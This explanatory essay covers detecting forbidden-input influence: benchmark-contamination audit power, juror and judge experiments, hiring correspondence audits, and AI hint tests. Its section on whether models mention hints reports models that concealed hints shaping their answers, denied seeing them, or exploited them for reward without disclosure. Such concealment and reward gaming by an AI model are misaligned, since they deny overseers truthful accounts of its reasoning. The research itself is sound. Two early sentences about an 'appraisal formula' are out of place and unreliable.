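A language model may have trained on only some of a benchmark's questions. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) work out the smallest fraction of exposed questions that an audit can detect.

Their auditor gives each question a score that tends to differ between questions the model has seen and questions it has not. The score might measure how probable the model finds the question's wording, for example. Scores for unseen questions follow one distribution, P₀, and scores for seen questions follow another, P₁. If the model has seen a fraction α of the benchmark, a question drawn at random has a probability α of being a seen one. The scores as a whole therefore follow the mixture

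Q = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁.

If 10% of the questions are seen ones, the average score moves a tenth of the way from the unseen average to the seen average. The auditor has to notice that movement against the random variation in the average, which shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, m. The size of the signal relative to the variation is

α × e × √m,

where e is the gap between the seen and unseen averages, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen scores. Shihab and colleagues call e the *efficacy* of the score. For 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the product has to reach about 2.49, the sum of the two constants in the appraisal formula. The appraisal batch was the case in which α is 1, because every valuation had shifted.

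A better score can raise e only up to a limit, which Shihab and colleagues call *separability* and write as ρ. The square of ρ is the average of (likelihood ratio − 1)² over unseen questions, where the likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the question was seen in training divided by its probability if it was not. If training on a question leaves no trace in what the auditor can observe, every likelihood ratio is 1, ρ is 0, and the auditor cannot detect the training however many questions they use.

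They then prove a limit that applies to any test. Its power can't exceed its false positive rate by more than

½√((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1).

If a model has seen 5% of a 500-question benchmark and ρ is 0.5, a test with a 5% false positive rate can have a power of at most about 35%. A test of the average score would have a power of only about 14%, even if its efficacy equaled ρ.

Solving for α gives the smallest fraction that an audit can detect with 80% power:

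α = 2.486 / (e√m).

With 500 questions and an efficacy of 0.5, the smallest exposed fraction the audit can reliably detect is about 22%, or 111 questions. A model could have trained on a hundred of the questions and still have a fair chance of passing. With an efficacy of 1, the threshold falls to 11%. With an efficacy of 0.1, the audit would be underpowered even if the model had seen the whole benchmark. To detect an exposed fraction of 5% with an efficacy of 0.5, the auditor would need almost 10,000 questions, and most auditors can't lengthen a benchmark that someone else wrote.

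The 22% figure also depends on the auditor already knowing the average score of unseen questions. If he has to estimate it from 250 fresh questions, the smallest detectable fraction rises to about 39%.

The size of the effect also depends on the form in which the material leaked. Shihab and colleagues continued training a 160-million-parameter model on data that included four copies each of 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They compared it with an otherwise matched model that didn't get the questions, and repeated this five times. On a common scale, the average effect on the scores was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with the words shuffled. Exposure to the answers alone had an effect of −0.01. It had seemed to leave a weak signal, but the matched model produced the same signal without having seen the answers. This suggests that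 a reviewer may struggle to detect a leaked answer key, though the study tested only one small model and one benchmark.

### An audit that finds nothing

Shihab and colleagues also tested whether their formula could predict how many items an auditor needs to check, and it did badly. They took twelve pairings of a small language model with a collection of texts, split each collection randomly in half, and trained the model further on one half. They could then build test sets with a known share of texts from the training half. Nine pairings passed their validity checks, one of which was that a classifier with no access to the model could not tell the two halves apart.

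For each of the nine, Shihab and colleagues used the formula to choose a sample size that should give 80% power when 20% of the texts had been seen. All nine samples, which ranged from 14 to 72 texts, were too small, and the actual power was between 1% and 74%. In related trials, the efficacy had changed little between the texts used for planning and those used for testing. They therefore suspect that the test was too conservative and that the formula's bell-curve approximation, which is least reliable for small samples, was inaccurate. They did not run the experiments that would separate these causes.

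A simulation of the actual test replaced the sample-size formula. In eight of the nine pairings, the sample sizes from the simulation gave between 79% and 92% power. In the ninth, the simulation produced no recommended size. The formula had given 22 texts for that pairing, which yielded 1% power.

The formula may be more trustworthy for samples in the hundreds. In the SQuAD experiment with exact copies, the formula gave required sample sizes of 371, 208 and 301 questions for three runs. The measured requirements were consistent with these, although Shihab and colleagues tested only sizes that doubled at each step. The 22% threshold is still better read as a rough guide than a guarantee.

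Another of their tools computes a lower limit for the exposed fraction that should be correct 95% of the time. It was never wrong in their tests, but only because it always returned zero. They estimate that the tool would need between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each comparison group to certify an exposed fraction of 10% to 20%.

Likelihood ratios show that a negative result can be weak evidence against contamination. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a 500-question benchmark is clean or that the model has seen 22% of it, and the efficacy is 0.5. The audit has 80% power, so a negative result lowers the probability of contamination from 50% to about 17%. If the alternative is that the model has seen 5%, power is about 14%, and a negative result lowers the probability only to about 48%. If an auditor reports no evidence of contamination without stating the audit's power to detect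 a given fraction, readers can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth.

Low power is also one reason detectors disappoint on real models. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports only 201 correct outcomes in 335 evaluations. One method was underpowered at the size of a typical benchmark, and another raised false alarms when its comparison texts were of a different kind.

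Calculating the test's power in advance requires matched examples that the model has certainly seen and others that it certainly has not. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders generally can't get these for a commercial model whose training data is secret. Their scores also came from the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, and they ran no tests using answers alone. A reviewer who sees only final answers has less information than they did, and usually can't calculate how much less.

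## Experiments in which people receive a forbidden input

The mock-jury figures used earlier to calculate the probability of necessity were invented, but researchers have run many real experiments of this kind. They give the same case to many people, choose at random who also receives the forbidden item, and compare the two groups' average outputs.

### Jurors who are told to disregard evidence

Psychologists have long used this design to study evidence that a judge has ruled out. Reinard and Reynolds (1976) randomly assigned sixty college students to read one of four versions of a trial transcript. One version left out the disputed testimony. The other three included it, but in one nobody objected, in another the judge admitted it, and in the third the judge ruled it inadmissible. The students who read that it was inadmissible did not disregard it.

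A ruling on evidence can itself affect jurors. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* explains that jurors may take an objection as a sign that a lawyer is worried about the testimony, and so see it as more important. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, therefore use separate groups for jurors who never hear the evidence, who hear it, who hear it and are then told to disregard it, and who also get extra help disregarding it.

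In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) pooled 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructing jurors to ignore it did not effectively remove its influence. Jurors may comply better when the judge gives a reason for the ruling.

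Inadmissible evidence can also help the defendant. *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts* describes an experiment in which mock jurors watched a videotaped murder trial containing inadmissible evidence for conviction, inadmissible evidence for acquittal, or neither. Those who saw the evidence for acquittal were less likely to convict than those who saw the evidence for conviction. It made no difference whether the judge's instructions stressed the defendant's rights or the accuracy of the verdict.

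According to *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence*, a 1988 article, jurors sometimes try so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they lean towards the defendant. An experiment can miss such effects when shifts for and against the defendant cancel out in the group averages.

### Judges who know the rule

US courts presume that a judge who hears inadmissible evidence in a trial without a jury will disregard it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), tested this with 265 sitting judges at five conferences. Each judge ruled on several short written cases. For each case, some judges received a version with the forbidden information and others a version without it. In most of the cases, the judges who received the information had to rule on its admissibility before deciding the case. The "with it" figures below exclude judges who ruled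 it admissible.

| Forbidden information | Outcome | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average award | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average award | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private admission to his lawyer | Rulings for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Sexual history of the complainant in a rape case | Convictions | 49% | 20% |
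| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average award | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What the police found in a search | Rulings that the search was justified | 24% | 28% |
| Confession taken after the suspect asked for a lawyer | Convictions | 18% | 21% |

Wistrich and colleagues conclude that the judges failed to ignore the first five kinds of information (counting the two settlement demands as one) and succeeded with the last two. The evidence of failure is weakest for the old fraud convictions, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 7.5% of the time.

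The two successes are also less certain than they look. In the search case, the police had found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a murder weapon, and the judges decided whether the officer had good enough grounds to search. With 93 judges, the experiment had an 87% chance of detecting an effect of 30 percentage points, but only a 20.5% chance of detecting one of ten points. A rough calculation from the confession figures gives a 95% range from 12 points fewer convictions to 18 points more, which is consistent with the confession having no effect or swaying one in ten judges.

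The result on searches surprised Wistrich and colleagues, because people judging a past decision almost always let the known outcome affect them. They suggest that judges may have rules of thumb for common situations, such as an officer who says he smelled drugs, and apply them without estimating the odds in each case. If so, a habit that fits one kind of case protected the judges, and a reviewer shouldn't expect the same protection in other kinds of cases.

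Leaving out the judges who admitted the information creates a different problem, because it partly undoes the random assignment. In the contract case, 36 judges heard the recording of the plaintiff's admission, and 12 of them ruled that the other side could have it. Presumably about a third of the comparison group would have ruled the same way, but nobody can tell which third. On the extreme assumption that all of those judges favoured the plaintiff, the rest would have ruled for him only about 33% of the time, close to the 29% among judges who heard the recording and excluded it. Counting everyone who heard the recording avoids that assumption, and the plaintiff then won 28% of the time, against 56% in the comparison group. But that count includes judges who thought they were allowed to use the recording.

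The settlement-demand case doesn't have this weakness, since the judges were reminded that the demands were inadmissible and all of their awards counted. The sentencing case mostly avoids it too. Of the 13 judges in the comparison group, 12 gave exactly 78 months, the lowest sentence in the recommended range, and Wistrich and colleagues excluded the other for going below it. Any subset of those 12 would therefore have the same average. Among the 13 judges who learned that the defendant's drug-making had endangered a 15-year-old girl, and who refused to count it against him, only six gave 78 months.

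Each of these effects would be hard to see in one judge's decision. The recommended range in the sentencing case was 78 to 97 months, so a sentence of 86 months looks ordinary. Half the judges who heard the $10 million demand awarded $1 million or less, and about a quarter of those who heard no figure awarded at least $1 million. Even the two comparison groups, which read nearly identical cases, had average awards of $1,396,000 and $808,000, mainly because a few very large awards can greatly change an average.

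The cases were short and hypothetical, and a real trial would give a judge much more to weigh against the forbidden item. Judges usually decide alone, without the discussion that some studies suggest helps mock jurors set inadmissible evidence aside. Wistrich and colleagues mention only one earlier experiment of this kind with judges, which found that evidence of safety measures a defendant had taken after an accident affected judges about as much as it affected ordinary adults.

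### Employers who see a name

Economists have used this design in actual hiring. In a *correspondence study*, researchers send fictitious applications to real vacancies, randomly assign each one a name that suggests a particular race or sex, and count the replies. The employers don't know they are in an experiment, so the stakes are real to them. US law forbids them to use race or sex in hiring, so the name is a forbidden input to the extent that it conveys either.

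The best-known study is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg more employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), whose data Kline and Walters summarise in *Reasonable Doubt* (2020). Bertrand and Mullainathan applied to 1,112 jobs in Boston and Chicago, sending each employer two applications with white-sounding names and two with black-sounding names. Employers called back 9.4% of the applications with white-sounding names and 6.3% of those with black-sounding names, or about one in 11 and one in 16.

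A single rejection is still very weak evidence that the name affected the outcome. If an applicant with a black-sounding name heard nothing, the probability that they would have got a call with a white-sounding name is only between 3% and 10%, by the formula for the probability of necessity, because employers ignored most applications with either kind of name.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger version, sending more than 83,000 applications for jobs at 108 of the largest U.S. companies. Distinctively black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the replies that black applicants lost.

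Kline and colleagues found no significant overall gap between men and women, but the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, larger than for race. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A reviewer who looked only at the overall gap would have wrongly concluded that employers were ignoring the applicant's sex.

Large audits of this kind continue, with *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) among the latest.

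### An objection about what the résumé leaves out

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out in 1993 that a gap in callbacks can arise even if employers think the two groups are equally good on average and hold them to the same standard. A résumé leaves out much of what employers care about, and employers may believe that these unseen qualities vary more in one group than in the other.

Suppose the bar for a callback is one unit above the level that the résumé indicates. In this invented example, the unseen part follows a bell curve and averages zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for white applicants and 0.8 for black applicants. Then 15.9% of the white applicants and 10.6% of the black applicants clear the bar. If everyone's résumé were instead one unit above the bar, the figures would be 84.1% and 89.4%, and the same employers would appear to favour black applicants.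 A difference in spread could also hide a real preference for one group by offsetting it.

The objection is serious for an economist who wants to know whether employers apply a harsher standard to black applicants, or how large the gap would be with other résumés. It is much less serious for the narrower claim that the name affected the outcome, because an employer who infers a different risk from a different name has still let the name change the decision. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) notes that US law generally forbids employers to judge individuals by the statistics of their group, even when doing so is profitable.

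In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), David Neumark responds by varying the quality of the résumés as well as the names. In the example, improving every résumé by half a unit brings white applicants closer to the bar by 0.5 of their standard deviation and black applicants closer by 0.625 of theirs. A researcher can recover both figures from the change in callback rates. Dividing the first by the second shows that black applicants' spread is 0.8 times white applicants'. The researcher can then calculate the gap that would remain if the spreads were equal, which here is zero. The method assumes that employers value the improvement, such as an extra year of experience, equally in both groups. If they discount black applicants' experience, that discount will wrongly appear in the calculation as a difference in spread.

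### How many applications justify an accusation

Kline and Walters set out to identify which employers a regulator should investigate, since a callback gap across a thousand employers doesn't show this. They treat each job as having two long-run callback rates, one for white applicants and one for black applicants, and count a job as discriminatory if the rates differ. This definition suits a regulator, who wants to know how an employer will treat future applicants, but a rejected applicant who sues has to show that discrimination affected the decision in her own case.

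Four applications to one job can never provide convincing evidence of discrimination on their own. Suppose an employer calls back both white applicants and neither black applicant. An employer who ignored race and called back two of the four would choose the two white applicants one time in six, which is too often to support an accusation. Kline and Walters therefore also use data from all the other jobs in the study.

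Suppose that employers called back exactly two of the four applicants for each of 100 jobs, and that for 50 of those jobs they called the two white applicants. (These numbers are also invented.) Without discrimination, this would have happened for only about 17 jobs. At least 40 jobs must have involved discrimination to explain the excess. This minimum assumes that employers called both white applicants for all 40, and did the same by chance for one sixth of the other 60, or 10 jobs. So chance explains at most 10 of the 50 cases, and the probability of discrimination is at least 80% for each of the 50.

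Kline and Walters refine this bound by using every pattern of callbacks at once. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, employers discriminated against black applicants for at least 13% of jobs, and for at least 72% of the jobs where they called two white applicants and no black ones. For a study by Nunley and colleagues (2015), who applied to 2,305 jobs for recent graduates, the corresponding lower bounds were 17% and 85%. Kline and Walters also analysed a study in which Arceo-Gomez and Campos-Vasquez (2014) sent eight applications to each of 802 jobs in Mexico City. Women got more callbacks than men overall (13.8% against 10.8%), but employers discriminated against men for at least 19% of jobs and against women for at least 9%.

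Kline and Walters needed a complete description of employers to estimate error rates, so they fitted a simpler model to the data of Nunley and colleagues. In this model, about 17% of jobs discriminate, all of them severely, and the rest ignore race. It gives only a 62% probability of discrimination for a job that called two white applicants and no black ones, well below the supposed minimum of 85%. The minimum is calculated to match the estimated callback frequencies exactly, including any sampling error, while the model smooths them out, which may explain the conflict. Whatever the explanation, the estimated probability that an employer discriminates depends noticeably on how the analyst models the other employers.

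Kline and Walters then imagine a regulator who investigates only when the probability of discrimination reaches 80%. With two white and two black applications per job, he makes almost no false accusations but also catches almost none of the employers who discriminate. If he were willing to investigate 1% of innocent employers, he would open more cases, but most of them would be mistakes because innocent employers are much more common.

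Detection improves when each job receives ten applications. In the version of their paper published in 2021, Kline and Walters estimate that a regulator could then detect 7–10% of discriminating jobs while wrongly investigating fewer than 0.2% of the others. The 10% rate comes from a test that deliberately makes the five black applicants strong and the five white applicants weak. An employer's preference for the weak applicants is harder to explain without discrimination, but the regulator must already know how much applicant quality normally affects employers' choices.

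Out of 1,000 jobs, about 170 would discriminate. With ten applications of mixed quality to each job, the regulator would catch about 13 of the 170 and wrongly investigate at most one or two of the other 830, so he could act on his list with some confidence. But about 157 discriminating jobs would pass, so passing the test lowers the probability that a job discriminates only from 17% to about 16%.

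These rates are for a regulator who knows how callback rates are distributed across employers. Kline and Walters also consider a more cautious regulator, who knows only what the earlier experiment can establish about that distribution and guards against the worst case consistent with that evidence. This regulator would raise the threshold from 80% to 83% and investigate slightly fewer jobs.

Sending hundreds of applications to each vacancy would not solve the problem, because the calculations assume that callbacks are independent. That assumption fails if an employer stops reading after finding a few good candidates or notices something odd. Kline and Walters found no sign of dependence with up to eight applications per job, but they expect the assumption to fail with many more.

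A large company has many vacancies, however, so a regulator can spread the applications across them. In the experiment with 108 companies, each company received about 770 applications on average. Kline and colleagues identified 23 of the companies as discriminating against black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%, or about one in the 23.

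## Experiments in which AI systems receive a forbidden input

Researchers can test an AI model more directly than they can test a judge or an employer, because they can ask the model the same question hundreds of times with the forbidden input and hundreds of times without it.

### The paired-prompt test

The hint test described earlier is a *paired-prompt test*, in which two versions of a prompt differ only in the forbidden input. To measure random variation, the researcher runs each version many times and counts how often the model gives the hinted answer.

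Suppose a model picks C in 5 of 100 runs without the hint and in 45 of 100 with it. The hint accounts for about 40 of the 45, give or take about 11 for random variation. The other five would probably have been C anyway, but the outputs don't show which five they are. By the formula for the probability of necessity, there is at least an 89% chance that a C chosen at random from the 45 would not have occurred without the hint.

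Many published tests ask each version of a question only once. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve models 498 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had picked that answer in an earlier conversation. Others placed the answer in a made-up data tag, presented it as what the automatic grader expected, or claimed that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The sixth added no text but moved the answer to position A. Young counted a hint as influential if the model's answer changed to the hinted one. By that count, the answer-key hint influenced 3,232 of 5,976 answers, the earlier-conversation hint 650, and the move to position A 186.

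Some of those changes may have nothing to do with the hint. Young set the *temperature* to zero. This setting controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable one. But any change to a prompt can still alter the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first is no evidence that the patient's gender affects the model's answers.

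If Young's models were about as unstable, and their random changes were spread evenly across the other three options, roughly 5% of answers would have switched to the hinted one by chance. This is only a guess, since the questions and settings differed. That 5% is more than the 3% that switched when the answer moved to position A, and it would explain about two fifths of the switches after the earlier-conversation hint. It would barely affect the stolen answer key result, where more than half the answers switched.

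*CRoS* (2026) describes a better design that makes chance matches rarer. The test uses only questions the model answers correctly without a hint, then adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

Yang and colleagues instead compared each targeted change with a rewording that altered about as many tokens. They applied this comparison to an earlier medical study, MedPerturb, which had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. The targeted change had a larger effect than the rewording in only 5 of 120 tests. About six such results would be expected by chance at a 5% significance threshold.

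The same method did find a gender bias when a model guessed people's occupations from short biographies. Changing the gender shifted the answers in a consistent direction, which is useful evidence because random instability should shift answers both ways. For example, twenty changed decisions show a systematic preference if all of them favour women, but not if ten favour women and ten go against them.

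### How far a hint moves the odds

Counting changed answers also misses smaller effects. If a hint lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the model's most probable answer is still "yes", so a test at temperature zero would not detect the change.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts by asking three small models the same questions hundreds of times. For each model, they chose 800 pairs of a question and a target answer, and attributed the hint to a professor, a friend or the user's dog. With 500 runs in each condition, two of the models produced about 1.6 million answers each.

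On average, the hint multiplied the odds of the hinted answer by roughly the same factor whatever the starting odds, at least when the model's probability of giving that answer without the hint was between 10% and 90%. The other answers became less likely but kept their proportions to one another. If the factor is 4, for example, an answer with a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) rises to 50% (odds of 1 to 1), one at 50% rises to 80%, and one at 80% rises to 94%. The same hint therefore produces 30 extra matches per hundred runs in the first two cases but only 14 in the third, so counting extra matches makes the hint look weaker when the model already favoured the hinted answer.

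The factor varied a lot between questions, so a benchmark average is a poor guide to a particular answer. But the dog hint and the friend hint mostly had large effects on the same questions, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. A reviewer examining one disputed answer would do better to test that question, even with a slightly different hint, than to rely on an average for other questions.

Attributing the hint to the professor had a larger effect than attributing it to the friend or the dog, whose effects were nearly identical. In two of the models, the hint raised the odds of the answer it named even when the prompt described its source as never correct, though that description should have lowered them. An instruction not to trust the source weakened the effect but didn't remove it. As with jurors, a reviewer therefore can't assume that a model ignored an input just because it was told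 to.

### Whether the model mentions the hint

A model's answer often comes with an explanation, and many models also write a *chain of thought*, step-by-step text produced before the answer. If these reliably mentioned the hint, the reviewer would not need statistics to detect its influence.

Early tests suggested that models don't disclose the hints that influence their answers. As Young recounts, Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added suggested answers from a supposed expert to the prompts, or arranged the answers to example questions in a pattern of positions. These changes shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. At Anthropic, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using the six categories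 of hint that Young later adopted. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training had taught a model to exploit such hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing a hint while giving the answer the hint suggested.

The rates in Young's tests were higher, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly double the Anthropic figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, his criteria were looser, and the model may have changed between the two tests. The scoring method also affects the rate. One automatic judge found that 69.7% of all influenced answers came with a mention of the hint, while a second method found 82.6%.

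The chance switches also make these figures harder to interpret. Models mentioned the earlier-conversation hint in only 35.5% of the cases where it appeared to change the answer. If many of those changes happened by chance, the models had no influence to mention in those cases, and the rate at which they mention a hint that did influence them is higher than 35.5%.

A separate count by Young is more relevant to someone who sees only the final answer. He searched for telltale words such as "professor" or "grader" and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released for public download, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Keyword searches are crude, but a gap this large suggests that a final answer can omit a hint discussed openly in the chain of thought.

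Asking the model afterwards is no more reliable. In *Would this change your answer?*, researchers asked models why they had given an answer. Without special training, the models almost never credited the hint, whether or not it had changed the answer. The researchers also asked a version of Claude Opus to explain the other models' answers. In tests where the user suggested an answer, it credited the hint every time, even when the hint had made no difference. Crediting the hint every time gives a likelihood ratio of 1, as does never crediting it.

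### Changing only the applicant's name

Researchers have adapted the résumé experiments described earlier to AI models that screen job applicants. They can give a model the same résumé under two names and compare the decisions directly, whereas an employer who received identical résumés would become suspicious.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took real résumés from information technology and changed the names to suggest a black or white, male or female applicant. They told the model in the prompt not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the open models they tested showed gaps of less than two percentage points, in line with earlier studies.

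They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading commercial models at the time, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps favoured women over men and black applicants over white ones, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan found that human employers favoured white applicants.

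It is unclear why the added details had this effect. Karvonen and Marks suspected the phrases about diversity in Meta's description, but gaps of a similar size remained when they deleted those phrases. Other prompt changes also had effects that would have been hard to predict. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

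A paired test that finds no difference therefore clears a model only for prompts like those in the test. The researcher also has to check that the task can produce a difference. If no applicant gets an interview, black and white applicants have equal interview rates even if their names affect how the model assesses them. Under the top-10% instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone, so Karvonen and Marks had to substitute an older model.

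Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and none of its written explanations mentioned race or gender. Some of those reversals may have been random, but the overall gap in that test was 10 to 11 points.

### When another field carries the same information

An employer might respond by deleting names from every résumé, but other details can still suggest an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks took résumés without names and added one line saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni network of either a historically black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured applicants from the historically black colleges.

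The college is a proxy for race, but it also conveys prestige and other things. To separate these, Karvonen and Marks neutralised patterns of activity inside the models that had varied with race on other prompts. Most of the college gap disappeared, which suggests that the models were responding largely to race. A reviewer who saw only the decisions could not have run this check.

Two auditing methods from 2016 show why proxies lead to disagreements about whether a model "uses" a forbidden input. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, replace one input with a random value, leave the others alone, and measure how much the output changes. Adler and colleagues, in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, alter the other inputs until nobody could infer the forbidden one from them, then measure how much accuracy the model loses.

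Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 100 from group X and 100 from group Y. Each application has two fields, group and college. Ninety of the X applicants and ten of the Y applicants went to North College, and everyone else went to South College. The model accepts all the applicants from North and nobody else.

Replacing the group field with random values changes no decisions, so by the first method the group has no influence. Replacing the college field with random values changes about half of the decisions. The model uses the college field but not the group field, so an employer who deleted the group field would get the same list of successful applicants.

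For the second method, the auditor has to break the link between group and college, for example by editing the college field until 50 applicants in each group appear to come from North. That takes 40 edits in each group, and all 80 change the decision. If the original decisions were all correct, the model's accuracy drops from 100% to 60%. By this measure, group has a large indirect influence, although the model never reads the group field.

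Both results are correct. The first matches the definition of influence used by Tschantz and colleagues, in which the other inputs stay fixed, and it suits a rule against consulting a particular field. The second suits a rule that the decision must not depend on anything the field would have revealed, but it can also treat a legitimate criterion as forbidden influence. If North teaches a skill that the job requires and South doesn't, the auditor's edits remove information that the employer was entitled to use. You can't tell from the output whether the model valued the skill or the group, and someone has to decide which uses of the college the rule permits.

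Changing one field at a time can also miss influence that passes through several fields. If a model rejects an applicant whenever either the name or the college suggests group Y, replacing only the name may not change the decision. Datta, Sen and Zick therefore also replace sets of inputs together.

### Putting test questions into the training data

With contamination, the forbidden input reaches the model during training, so researchers can't remove it from the prompt. They have to train at least two versions of the model, one with the test material and one without. Singh's *LeakScale* does the most to make the two versions comparable.

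Each of its 2,048 tasks shows a short computer program with one value missing, four candidates for that value, and an arbitrary code. Only a made-up registry, which is not part of the task, links the code to the right candidate. The model picks a candidate, and a fixed program inserts it and runs the result on hidden test data. Singh ran all four candidates beforehand and kept a task only if exactly one passed every test and the others each failed at least a quarter.

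Half the tasks used SQL, a language for querying databases, and half used the programming language Python. For each language, Singh trained two *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters, for each of two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Each adapter learned half of the registry entries. Both received the same amount of training and were tested on every task, so the gains can't be due to easier tasks or to extra training in general.

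Singh tested both the original and adapted models on three versions of each task, with 16 runs per version, for a total of 589,824 answers. The gains below are in percentage points.

| Model and language | Accuracy without the leak | Accuracy with the leak | Gain, exact task | Gain, reworded | Gain, data fields renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
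| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All twelve gains are too large to attribute to chance variation between tasks. But a single correct answer is weak evidence that the leak influenced the outcome. Even in the row with the largest gain, a correct answer is only 1.4 times as probable with the leak as without it. About 70% of the exposed version's correct answers would have been correct anyway, assuming the leak never turned a right answer into a wrong one.

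The exact sizes of the gains matter less than the fact that all of them are positive. Singh applied the adapters at between 28% and 44% of full scale, and other settings would probably have produced different gains. He also trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks, so the margins of error don't show how much the results would vary if he repeated the training.

The gains survived rewording, but the arbitrary code stayed the same in all three versions of a task. A model that had learned to connect the code with the right value could still use that connection when everything else had changed. The result therefore does not show that paraphrasing a benchmark fails to defeat contamination.

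Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found the opposite with MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on data containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test. Up to ten copies made little difference to the score on the original problems, but around 100 copies raised it to near the maximum. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones, solving at most 0.04%. The contaminated models had memorised long solutions, but recalling them depended on the original wording, and the reworded problems contained nothing like Singh's code to trigger that recall.

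Memorised solutions were also sensitive to sampling temperature. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models that had seen ten copies or fewer. One wrong token can spoil the rest of a recited solution, and a longer solution gives more chances for such an error. Two reviewers who ran the same model at different temperatures could therefore measure very different effects of the same contamination.

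Exposure changed the models' probabilities well before it changed their scores. With a single copy in the training data, almost all the models assigned the text of the test solutions a higher probability than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate any amount of clean training could have produced. That estimate extrapolates a trend well beyond the models they trained. Still, someone with access to the probabilities might have noticed the exposure while the answers looked normal.

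### Why the results don't transfer to another model's past

Gemma scored about 35% on the leaked SQL tasks. Singh designed these tasks to make skill useless, so only the leak could explain a score well above the 25% expected from guessing. The same score on an ordinary four-option benchmark wouldn't suggest that the model had seen the questions, because one that knows a little about the subject could score 35% without any leak.

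A reviewer also can't subtract a standard gain from a suspicious score, because the gain varies by model and task. In Singh's experiment, the leak helped Gemma more than three times as much as Mistral on SQL, but helped Mistral more on Python. The number of copies of the test in the training data doesn't reliably predict the gain either, because the share they make up depends on how much other data there is. For the largest of Schaeffer's models, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, the same copies would make up about 0.0014%, though a bigger model may also need fewer copies to memorise the test.

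Later training can also hide or alter the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on more fresh text diluted it, as Bordt and colleagues had found with multiple-choice questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models further on MATH's official practice problems, the test solutions became more predictable to models that had seen few copies of the test and less predictable to models that had seen many. Two models with the same exposure to the test could thus end up with quite different scores.

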